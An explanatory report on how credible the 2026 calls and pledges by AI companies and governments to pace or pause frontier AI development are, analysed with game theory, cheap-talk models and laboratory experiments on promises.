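# How credible are calls by AI developers and states to pause or restrain AI?

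## What makes a call for restraint credible?

Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the heads of four leading AI companies endorsed slower AI development. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, began with an essay. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX had absorbed the AI developer xAI, agreed an hour later, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and then Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind. Late that night David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He would otherwise dismiss the whole episode as lobbying or electioneering (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

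The AI companies calling for restraint build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and compete hard for customers and capital. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warns of loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption, and argues that work to prevent these dangers needs time to keep up. ABC News pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that any of these companies could, in theory, slow its models at any time. It is less clear whether a company's willingness to slow down alone is a fair test of its sincerity, and the same difficulty arises when one government urges others to hold back.

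### Calls, pledges and pauses

Restraint here means choosing to develop or deploy AI more slowly, or less far, than one could. A *pause* is a temporary halt to some defined kind of AI development. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with technological threats to humanity's survival, called for a six-month pause on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. *Pacing* means slowing how fast capabilities improve without halting development. Amodei says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

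A *call* is a public statement that AI development should be restrained, and it need not bind the speaker. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement urging the US government to back an international effort to build tools for steering the pace of automated AI development. The signatories did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder reported in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

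A *pledge* is a statement that the speaker itself will hold back, and a *conditional pledge* is a promise to hold back if named others do the same. Anthropic came close to a conditional pledge in June 2026, when it wrote in *When AI builds itself* that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that the other leading developers verifiably did so too. This is a little weaker than a promise because "expect" expresses a forecast. Fortune (2026) described the company as urging an industry-wide pause, but Anthropic had said only that the world should have the *option* of one.

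A statement is *credible* when it gives the audience good reason to expect that the speaker will do what it says. Taken literally, a call for restraint promises nothing, so it can't pass or fail this test. People still reasonably judge whether calls are credible, because they hear an implied pledge that the speaker would go along with the restraint if it came about. A call is credible when it gives them good reason to believe that pledge. Whether the speaker is right about the danger is a separate question, since a company could exaggerate the risks and still keep its word.

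### Who has to be convinced

Rivals need the most assurance. A competitor deciding whether to slow down needs to know how likely the speaker is to slow down too, and whether it would find out in time if the speaker did not.

A government needs to know whether companies would keep to voluntary limits or would have to be bound by law. Some legislators have already decided that law is needed. Josh Gottheimer, a member of the US House of Representatives, backed the employees' statement while asking for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). The companies' sincerity matters less to such legislators, because the rules would apply either way. Foreign governments are rivals too, but some purposes require less of their trust. *Demonstrating Restraint*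 (2026) examines how the United States could promise not to use a decisive lead in AI to trample its adversaries, which is restraint in using power rather than in building it. The paper concludes that this reassurance might work merely by keeping adversaries from becoming afraid enough to start a preventive war.

The public has to judge whether the danger is real and who should have the power to set the pace. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that people should take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power. This argument holds even if Amodei's concern is genuine, because people can believe him without wanting him in charge.

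Employees see more of a company's conduct than outsiders do, and they can leave if they think management won't hold back when a launch is due and a competitor is ahead. Days before Amodei's essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

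Investors want to know what restraint would cost them, and here a company has an awkward problem. At the time of the essay, as Karpf notes, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. A rival wants to hear that the speaker will give up revenue or a lead; a shareholder hopes that it won't. When a call for restraint leaves investors untroubled, a rival has some reason to wonder whether the speaker expects to give up anything. (Investors might also stay calm because they expect all companies to slow together and lose little. Their calm is weak evidence.)

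### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can make the rival's question exact. Suppose that companies A and B each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between restraint and racing. The numbers below are illustrative and measure how good each outcome is for a company, with A's payoff first and B's second. In the *prisoner's dilemma* they are:

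| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. A gets one more point by racing in either case. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained. A would race whatever it believed about B, even if B proved that it was going to restrain.

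Journalists and participants often describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls it the "classic" case, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down, but anyone who slows down alone risks defeat.

Now change the payoffs so that joint restraint is the best outcome of all, better even than racing past a rival that has stopped. This is the *assurance game*, also known as the stag hunt:

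| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here A does best by matching B, restraining if B restrains and racing if B races. Joint restraint and joint racing are both stable, meaning neither company gains by changing course alone. Which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do.

How sure does A have to be? Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimation, that B restrains.

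- Restraint pays A 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p* on average.
- Racing pays A 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* on average.

Restraint does at least as well as racing for A when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, that is, when *p*, the chance A gives to B's restraint, is at least two thirds. If A puts that chance at 60 percent, it expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races, even though it thinks B will probably hold back and it would most prefer that both do.

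The two-thirds threshold depends on these payoffs. If A could detect B's racing early enough to partly catch up, so that A's payoff for restraining alone was 1 instead of 0, the threshold would drop to one half.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that AI development may well resemble the assurance game, because racing endangers the racer too. He imagines two countries that could build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The chance of human extinction is 10 percent if neither rushes, 50 percent if only your country rushes, and 60 percent if only the other does. A country has strong reason to rush if it expects its rival to rush, but if it expects its rival to wait, rushing would raise the risk of extinction from 10 to 50 percent.

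Whether that is enough to make the country wait depends on how much it values being on top. If extinction counts as 0 and a surviving world led by one's own side counts as 1, rushing alone is worth 0.5, and joint restraint is worth 0.9 times the value of a surviving world that neither side dominates. Restraint is the better choice if that shared world is worth more than about 0.56. So two governments could agree on every estimate of danger and still be playing different games, because one of them cares more about supremacy. Carlsmith also allows for an actor that fits neither table, one that thinks the danger is imaginary and would not want everyone to slow down.

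Formal models of AI competition give similar results. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. When the states fear a rival's victory more than a loss of control, racing is the only stable outcome, especially if they are nearly level. The prisoner's dilemma is one case of this. If they fear catastrophe more, they can enter an assurance game, which the paper calls the world of Trust, where the outcome depends on diplomacy and signals of intent. If they fear it more still, each pauses whatever the other does.

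Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a comparable three-way division for two companies that care only about profit. Each company chooses its speed at every moment, and a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible once the more advanced company moves ahead of the state of safety. Only racing is an equilibrium at low risk, only pacing is at high risk, and both are possible in between. Pacing is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them. The model suggests that a company's fear for its own profits may be enough to make its call for restraint credible, even to a rival that doesn't think it virtuous.

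### Two reasons for doubt

A rival that hears a call for restraint can doubt it on two quite different grounds.

The speaker may be insincere. An actor's *type* is what it really wants, which others cannot observe directly. Here, an actor either prefers joint restraint or would rather pledge restraint and keep racing while others hold back. In the tables, a company with the assurance payoffs ranks joint restraint above racing past a restrained rival, 4 to 3, and a company with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs ranks them in the opposite order. Both get 0 if they slow down alone, so both can truthfully say that no company can stop by itself without losing out, and both would willingly sign a statement asking everyone to slow down. The remark that Axios takes as a sign of a prisoner's dilemma therefore fits either game equally well.

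Sacks's dare has the same problem. A company that sincerely wants joint restraint will keep building if it thinks the chance that its rivals will show restraint is below two thirds. A company whose call for restraint was insincere will also keep building. Refusing the dare therefore does not show whether a company was sincere.

The other reason to doubt such a call is the *commitment problem*, which is that even a sincere promise may not be in the speaker's interest to keep when the time comes. Suppose a company with the assurance payoffs pledges to hold back, and a year later discovers a method that would put it far ahead, so that racing alone is now worth 5 to it instead of 3. The company was sincere when it made the pledge, but its interests have since changed, and a rival with any foresight would have worried about that from the start.

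A developer or state that sincerely wants a pause can also be tempted to break it from the first day. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries that both gain from stopping together, and finds that each still has an incentive to advance in secret. Anthropic conceded the same point about its own industry in June. It called the incentive to cheat in secret "enormous", since a company that kept going while its competitors stopped might end up in front.

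The two doubts compound, so a rival that is fairly confident on both counts may still race. Suppose it is 80 percent sure that the speaker is sincere, and 80 percent sure that a sincere speaker would keep its word under pressure. If an insincere speaker always races, the chance of restraint is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. That is below two thirds, so the rival races.

When an audience can't tell whether a speaker sincerely wants restraint, it needs evidence. It can look for the speaker to do something that a pretender would lose too much by copying, or it can check what the speaker did in the past when restraint required sacrifice. Such evidence can establish what the speaker wants today, but not what it will want in two years. Even a sincere company that knows its own weakness can't vouch for what it will want then.

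Solving the commitment problem requires an arrangement, made now, that will later make breaking the pledge either impossible or against the speaker's interests, with enough checking to catch a breach. This works whether or not the speaker is sincere, but it usually requires cooperation from others and sometimes legal support. Nicholas Felstead, a specialist in competition law, warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that the terms that would make a joint pause hold could also help to prove an unlawful agreement between competitors.

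A small change to the prisoner's dilemma shows how the remedies work together. Suppose both companies make conditional pledges, and a company that races while the other holds back is certain to incur a penalty of 2. Racing past a restrained rival now yields 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from joint restraint. If both race, neither incurs the penalty, so each still gets 1 and that outcome remains stable. This turns the dilemma into an assurance game, in which restraint is worthwhile if the rival restrains with a probability of at least one half. Each company still has to believe that the other will hold back, but without the penalty even complete trust would not have made restraint worthwhile.

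## What have AI developers called for and promised?

A company or government estimating how likely its rivals are to hold back would start with what those rivals have said they will do. The main statements of 2026 came between June and the end of November. Most combine advice to governments or competitors with a promise, usually much shorter, about the speaker's own conduct.

### June to September

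Anthropic made its conditional pledge in a June post on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. The pledge depends on verified restraint by the other leading developers, so a rival that announced a pause would also have to prove it had paused before the pledge could take effect.

In July, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) wrote that the world lacks the tools to set the pace of AI development deliberately. The statement asks for US help in building those tools, but it sets no speed, threshold or date and doesn't ask any company to act. On slowing down, it says only that society "may need the option to buy time".

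The list of signatories has since grown to 1,386. It includes Amodei, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, according to a headline from The Information listed in the newsletter The AI Daily Brief.

Comments added by some signatories show that they wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, spoke only of a "possible need" for coordination, but wanted companies to begin designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, warned that a bad implementation could make things worse. Signing is good evidence that someone wants the tools to exist, but much weaker evidence that they want to use them soon.

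Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, was the first to promise restraint that did not depend on rivals. In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, he wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", where scaling means training models with ever more computing power. OpenAI would decide when this was needed, and Pachocki gives no test that outsiders could use to judge that for themselves.

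He made that promise on behalf of the company, but presents his more specific judgments as his own. He believes that no company has solved alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established", and suggests that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce those bars.

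The essay also gives reasons to keep going. Pachocki says OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence against other AI. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, concluded that OpenAI's default plan was still to move quickly. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, noted that on the same day the company reported 3.1 workdays of AI-agent labour for every human workday.

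OpenAI's undated statement *Our principles* has a milder version of the same idea and, like Anthropic in June, uses the word "expect". The company expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

### The three steps and the replies

Amodei set out three steps on 12 September:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
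2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible".

Inspection is the only step Anthropic took on alone. Amodei calls it the key to verifying any promise about pace, but a company can let evaluators in and keep training just as fast. The other two steps contain the limits on speed, and they depend on other companies and governments.

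Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent that time on alignment. He also argues that developers could slow down together without losing their commercial advantage, and without the United States losing its lead.

Brewster (2026) reported in *'Dario is right'* that Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," while Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Berkowitz summed up the new position of the four companies, including Google DeepMind, as putting safety ahead of growth even at a cost. Altman endorsed the essay's aim, but Musk's reply leaves unclear which parts of the essay he endorsed. Neither man's reply commits his company to any step, even the first, which a company could take on its own.

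### The essays of 30 November

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned from coordination to law. He proposed five principles for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
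2. Government agencies or testers they license must examine frontier models. The government can block a release, and also training or internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A "speed limit" prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding.
5. Once models pass certain capability thresholds, the law blocks training or deployment unless safety and security have improved to match.

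The speed limit is the most specific proposal in the 2026 statements. A company that finishes a frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The delay would slow the feedback loop in which each new model speeds up work on the next.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, expects the wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). That is the median of a wide range, based on the generous assumptions that the speed limit starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If the estimate is anywhere near right, the speed limit would cause a much shorter delay than the year or two that Amodei wanted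 in September. The rest would have to come from longer waits or from the capability thresholds, whose levels have not yet been set.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect a company from liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points. The Straits Times, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), reported that Anthropic also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period for itself. Parekh notes that Amodei calls such steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

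The same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

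The two also wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its own future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make this commitment. But they call it imperative to continue building smarter AI. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that did not. They say only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

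Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, criticized the proposal in a short commentary that shares the essay's title, *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair to the proposal as it stands, since no model that OpenAI might train next month would break it. It is less fair to the underlying idea, because a limit that rises can still restrain a company if someone else decides when it rises.

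### Who would have to do what

The table separates the calls from the pledges. Several statements contain both and so take up more than one row.

| Statement | Call or pledge | Whom it binds | Condition | What it limits | From when | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Conditional pledge, worded as a forecast | Anthropic | Other leading developers verifiably do the same | Its AI development | When the others slow or pause | Open, though others' restraint must be verifiable |
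| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Call on the US government | No one | None | Nothing yet; it seeks tools for pacing | No date | No one |
| Pachocki, 6 September: withholding scaling | Pledge | OpenAI | "As needed" | Further scaling | When OpenAI sees the need | No one named |
| Pachocki, 6 September: safety bars | Call | Frontier developers | Authorities make the bars mandatory | Scaling beyond what developers can show to be safe | No date | Auditors, agencies or international bodies |
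| Amodei, 12 September: step one | Pledge, plus a call for governments to require the same of others | Anthropic | None | Nothing; it opens the company to inspection | At once | Embedded evaluators |
| Amodei, 12 September: step two | Call | Frontier companies in democracies | Companies agree, with government support | The rate of unchecked progress | No date | Embedded evaluators |
| Amodei, 12 September: step three | Call | Governments | Coordination proves possible | Open | No date | Open |
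| Altman's and Musk's replies, 12 September | Call | No one | None | The pace of the frontier | No date | No one |
| Amodei, 30 November: five principles | Call for a law | Companies at or near the frontier, including Anthropic | Legislators pass it | Training, release, and the use of new models in AI research | When it becomes law | Evaluators, licensed testers and government |
| Amodei, 30 November: "we would stop" | Pledge | Anthropic | It stops believing that safe AI is possible | Its AI development | When its belief changes | No one named |
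| OpenAI, 30 November: evolving limits | Call | Every frontier developer | Developers agree on the limits | How far superintelligence exceeds people | No first threshold | No one named |
| OpenAI, 30 November: human control | Pledge | OpenAI | Superintelligence would cost people control of their future | Building superintelligence | Open | No one named |

The "we would stop" row comes from a remark in brackets by Amodei, who believes that AI can be built safely and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Taken literally, this is the most demanding promise in the table, because Anthropic would stop regardless of what its rivals did. But it depends on what Anthropic believes, which nobody outside the company can observe.

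OpenAI's promise to withhold scaling "as needed" has the same weakness, because OpenAI could keep it without ever withholding anything, as long as it never found the need. No visible conduct would break the promise, so a rival learns little from it about how likely OpenAI is to hold back.

Outsiders can tell whether Anthropic has kept its pledge to let evaluators in, but that pledge does not slow anything down. Anthropic's 14-day wait does impose a specific delay, though the company remains free to end the experiment. Every proposal that would both limit speed and give someone else the power to check compliance depends on a law or agreement that does not yet exist.

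A company's call for a law is unusual because the law would also bind the company. Amodei's five principles would restrict Anthropic along with everyone else, but a rival could not tell from them what Anthropic will do if the law never passes.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Google DeepMind's support comes mostly from its senior people. Hassabis endorsed a slower pace in September, and Legg and Jasjeet Sekhon, the company's chief strategy officer, had signed the July statement. Sekhon wrote that people could manage the risks only by building the tools to pace the riskiest capabilities before they need them. Sekhon's argument supports being able to slow down but leaves open when Google DeepMind would want to.

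Meta was not one of the four companies that Berkowitz counted on 12 September, but its chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July statement and commented that AI may be progressing faster than society is ready for. So did Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta. Both commented in a personal capacity, so their comments do not commit Meta to anything.

The evidence for xAI's position is Musk's reply. Parekh also reports reactions from two companies that supply the developers with computing power. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed with Amodei within hours, but Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed.

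The American statements differ in how they treat Chinese developers. Amodei's second step covers only companies in democratic countries. He leaves China to governments, and wants the United States to keep its export controls in the meantime. Altman and Brockman address "every frontier lab", which, read literally, includes the Chinese ones. The twenty names shown at the top of the July list include nobody from a Chinese company (or from xAI), but that is weak evidence about who is among the other 1,366.

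It matters whether the "other leading developers" in Anthropic's June pledge include Chinese companies. If they do, Anthropic would need proof of restraint from companies that American inspectors can't enter at will. If they don't, a few American companies could meet the condition, but Anthropic would then be promising to pause while Chinese developers carried on.

### Is any of this a call to pause?

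The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called for a pause. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because developers would have had no good use for the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Trying to solve their alignment problems felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong.

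That argument supports slowing down now, but it doesn't show why a pause would be wrong. If extra time has become useful, a pause would provide more of it. In November, Amodei called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for separate reasons: he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that safe AI is possible.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also prefers pacing. He thinks halting progress and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder, whereas pacing lets people speed up when they are comfortable with security and slow down when institutions can't cope. But he concedes that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice. He expects opponents to keep accusing supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters to claim benefits that would never arrive.

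Lifland and his colleagues want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. They would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing to China.

They disagree with Amodei mainly about how long the safety work will take. They think making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international deal is probably necessary. According to Parekh, Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, so by his own figures, slowing down by "an extra year or two" could use up all of it unless China slowed too. Amodei's answer is partly to hold China back by tightening export controls, but the controls would have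 to work very well to make up the difference.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence. He grants that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts its own interests, but he considers even the safety standard it holds up to others badly inadequate. Amodei denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

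Part of the dispute is over what counts as a pause. Amodei rejects a general halt to AI development, but his waiting period would stop companies from doing one specific thing for 60 to 90 days, and his capability thresholds could stop a training run until its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman's thresholds would work similarly. These are pauses in the narrow sense of temporary halts to a defined kind of development. Fortune's account of the June post mistakenly presented an option to pause as a demand for one.

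The change from June to November is harder to dismiss. If the only objection to a pause is that it is infeasible, Anthropic could still keep its June pledge by joining one that others proved feasible. But if a pause is also undesirable, it is less clear why Anthropic would join. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states would largely disappear in a verified pause that included them. His other two reasons, the benefits of AI and his confidence that safe AI is possible, would be just as strong. A rival that was willing to stop, and able to prove it, could not tell from the two texts whether Anthropic would stop too.

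## Can a promise that costs nothing tell anyone anything?

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and it binds no one. Most of the 2026 pledges are close to this. OpenAI, for instance, gave up nothing by promising to withhold scaling "as needed".

Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that a promise can be informative to a rival even if making it has no direct consequences for the speaker. Listeners act on what they hear, and their actions affect the speaker. If a false belief would lead the listener to do something that also hurts the speaker, the speaker has a reason to tell the truth.

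### When free talk informs

Their example is a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, while the employer does not. The employer has one demanding job and one easy job. If Sally would hate a job that doesn't suit her ability, she will describe her ability truthfully, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless because it pays better, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

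Many speakers fall somewhere in between. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much they can convey. In their model, a sender knows where the truth lies on a scale and sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects both. The sender in effect reveals only which part of the scale contains the truth.

Suppose a company knows how dangerous its next model is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the government thinks every value equally likely. The government wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The company wants them 0.1 stricter, perhaps because strict rules also hold back smaller competitors. If the government believed any exact figure the company reported, the company would report 0.1 more than the true value. The government would learn to subtract 0.1, and the company would then add more.

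Two vague messages can still convey some information. The company reports "moderate" danger below 0.3 and "severe" danger above it, and the government sets rules at the average of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A company whose model is at 0.2 would like rules at 0.3. It honestly reports moderate danger, because exaggerating would lead to rules at 0.65, which is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is. The further apart the two sides' interests are, the vaguer the messages have to be. Once the company wants rules 0.25 stricter than the government does, nothing it says about the danger is informative.

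Even when a speaker and a listener have identical interests, the listener may ignore everything the speaker says. If rivals ignore all pledges, a speaker loses nothing by making them at random, and the rivals are then right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a *babbling equilibrium*, and one always exists. Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd when the speaker has no reason to lie. They argue that people start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

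A pledge differs from a claim about danger or ability because it concerns something the speaker has yet to do. There are two tests for such a message:

- It is *self-committing* if the speaker would have an incentive to carry it out once the listener believed it.
- It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true, and only then.

A message that passes both tests is highly credible. For example, two friends want to eat together, and one tells the other which restaurant she is going to. She wants him to believe her only if she is really going there, and if he believes her, she will want to go.

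In the prisoner's dilemma, the message "I will restrain" is neither self-committing nor self-signalling. A company that has convinced its rival to hold back gets 4 by racing and 3 by keeping its word, and it wants the rival to hold back whether or not it plans to do the same. In the assurance game, the message is self-committing, since a company that has convinced its rival gets 4 by restraining and 3 by racing. But it is still not self-signalling, because a company that plans to race also wants its rival to hold back. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that this makes the message worthless.

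### Aumann's argument

Joint restraint in the assurance game is stable, or in the language of game theory a *Nash equilibrium*. It seems natural that players who agree on such an outcome will keep to it. Aumann (1990), in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing*, denied this. With the assurance payoffs used earlier, the argument goes:

1. A promise that binds no one can change what B does only if it tells B something about what A will do.
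2. It tells B something only if A is more likely to make the promise when it is going to restrain than when it is going to race.
3. If A is going to restrain, it wants B to restrain too, because A then gets 4 instead of 0.
4. If A is going to race, it still wants B to restrain, because A then gets 3 instead of 2.
5. So A says "I will restrain" in both cases, as long as there is any chance that the words will sway B.

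B therefore learns nothing from the promise. If B thought beforehand that there was a 60 percent chance A would hold back, it still thinks so afterwards, and it races.

The fourth step depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 2 to A, the same as racing together, then an A that planned to race would not care what B did and would have no reason to lie. But the step is hard to deny for AI developers, because a company that plans to race would rather have a slow competitor than a fast one.

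The fifth step is easier to question. With these payoffs, A would plan to race only if it expected B to race. If A thinks its promise will persuade B to restrain, it should change its plan and restrain too. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reports that Joseph Farrell found the argument compelling if A decides on its move before its message, but thought matters "rather unclear" if the message comes first.

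Schlag and Vida (2020) formalized that distinction in *Believing When Credible*. They assume that listeners believe a message whenever believing it makes sense. Under that assumption, talking about future intentions leads both players in Aumann's game to the best outcome, but talking about a hidden move already made achieves nothing.

Farrell's reply only helps a speaker with assurance payoffs. A company with prisoner's dilemma payoffs has no reason to change its plan if it expects its rival to believe it, because deceiving the rival gets it the best outcome it can have. Baliga and Morris (1998), in *Cheap Talk and Co-ordination with Payoff Uncertainty*, studied players who are unsure of each other's payoffs. They proved that cheap talk makes no new equilibrium outcomes possible if what a player wants the other to do doesn't depend on the player's own type or action. Both of the earlier tables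 meet this condition, since each company always prefers its rival to restrain. Talk might still help the players settle on an outcome that was already possible.

### What happened in the laboratory

Charness tested the argument on 252 people, mostly students, at a university in Barcelona. In the main version, one player in each anonymous pair marked a slip of paper to show which option they intended to choose, and the other read it before both chose. They played ten rounds, with partners changing at random. One set of payoffs had the same two-thirds threshold as the assurance game above, and the other two had thresholds of five sixths and seven eighths.

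Senders promised to cooperate 315 times out of 330, and both players then did so 282 times. The threshold made little difference. When other groups played the same games without messages, both players cooperated 16 percent of the time.

In a prisoner's dilemma, senders promised to cooperate 71 times out of 90 and kept the promise 7 times, so the players did not simply feel bound by what they had written. Farrell's point about timing also held up. When senders in the assurance game had to choose before writing their message, and everyone knew it, both players cooperated after fewer than half of the promises. Two of the six groups almost always cooperated, two soon stopped almost entirely, and two remained mixed.

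*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) found promises far less reliable. In its experiment, 160 people at the University of Manchester played ten rounds, each with a new partner. In the sessions with messages, both players announced their intentions simultaneously by computer before choosing. When the payoffs fitted Aumann's argument, both partners kept an agreement to cooperate only a quarter of the time. In a comparison game, the safe option paid the same whatever the partner did, so a player who meant to choose it gained nothing by lying. Pairs in that game kept 93 percent of their agreements.

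| Experiment | Game | Promises or agreements to cooperate | Times both then cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charness | Assurance, message first | 315 | 282 (90%) |
| Charness | Assurance, choice first | 147 | 68 (46%) |
| Charness | Prisoner's dilemma | 71 | 1 (1%) |
| Clark and colleagues | Assurance | 130 | 32 (25%) |
| Clark and colleagues | Comparison game, no gain from lying | 148 | 137 (93%) |

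The payoffs do not explain why the Barcelona players did so much better, because Charness also ran the Manchester assurance game with a single written message, and both players cooperated after 101 of 120 promises. Charness reaches no firm conclusion about the reason. Perhaps two simultaneous messages are harder to interpret, or people trust paper more than a screen, or students in the two cities expected different things of each other.

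Even in Manchester, messages raised joint cooperation in the assurance game from 5.5 to 18.5 percent of rounds. Aumann was therefore right that such promises are fragile, but if we read his argument as a prediction that they will have no effect, it is wrong.

Competition law is also based on the assumption that mere talk can work. Suppose one of two rival firms says, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." The firm making the offer would want its rival to cut output even if it planned to cheat by not cutting its own, so the offer is not self-signalling. Yet competition law discourages rivals from talking about prices, and Farrell and Rabin think that experiments and common sense generally support the law.

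### From students to companies and states

The Barcelona players earned about ten dollars each, while a company that broke a promise to slow down might gain a decisive lead. The players also decided for themselves whether to keep their promises, within minutes of making them. A chief executive who promises restraint may be overruled by investors or replaced before the time comes to keep the promise, and a government may lose an election before then.

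Promises by AI companies and governments are in some ways more reliable than the students' promises. The students were anonymous and had little reputation to protect, while companies and governments deal with the same few rivals for years.

The most important difference is that the students knew each other's payoffs, so everyone in the assurance game could see that a partner would gain by keeping an agreement. An AI company can't see whether its rival has assurance payoffs or prisoner's dilemma payoffs. This matters because promises worked very well in the assurance game but hardly at all in the prisoner's dilemma.

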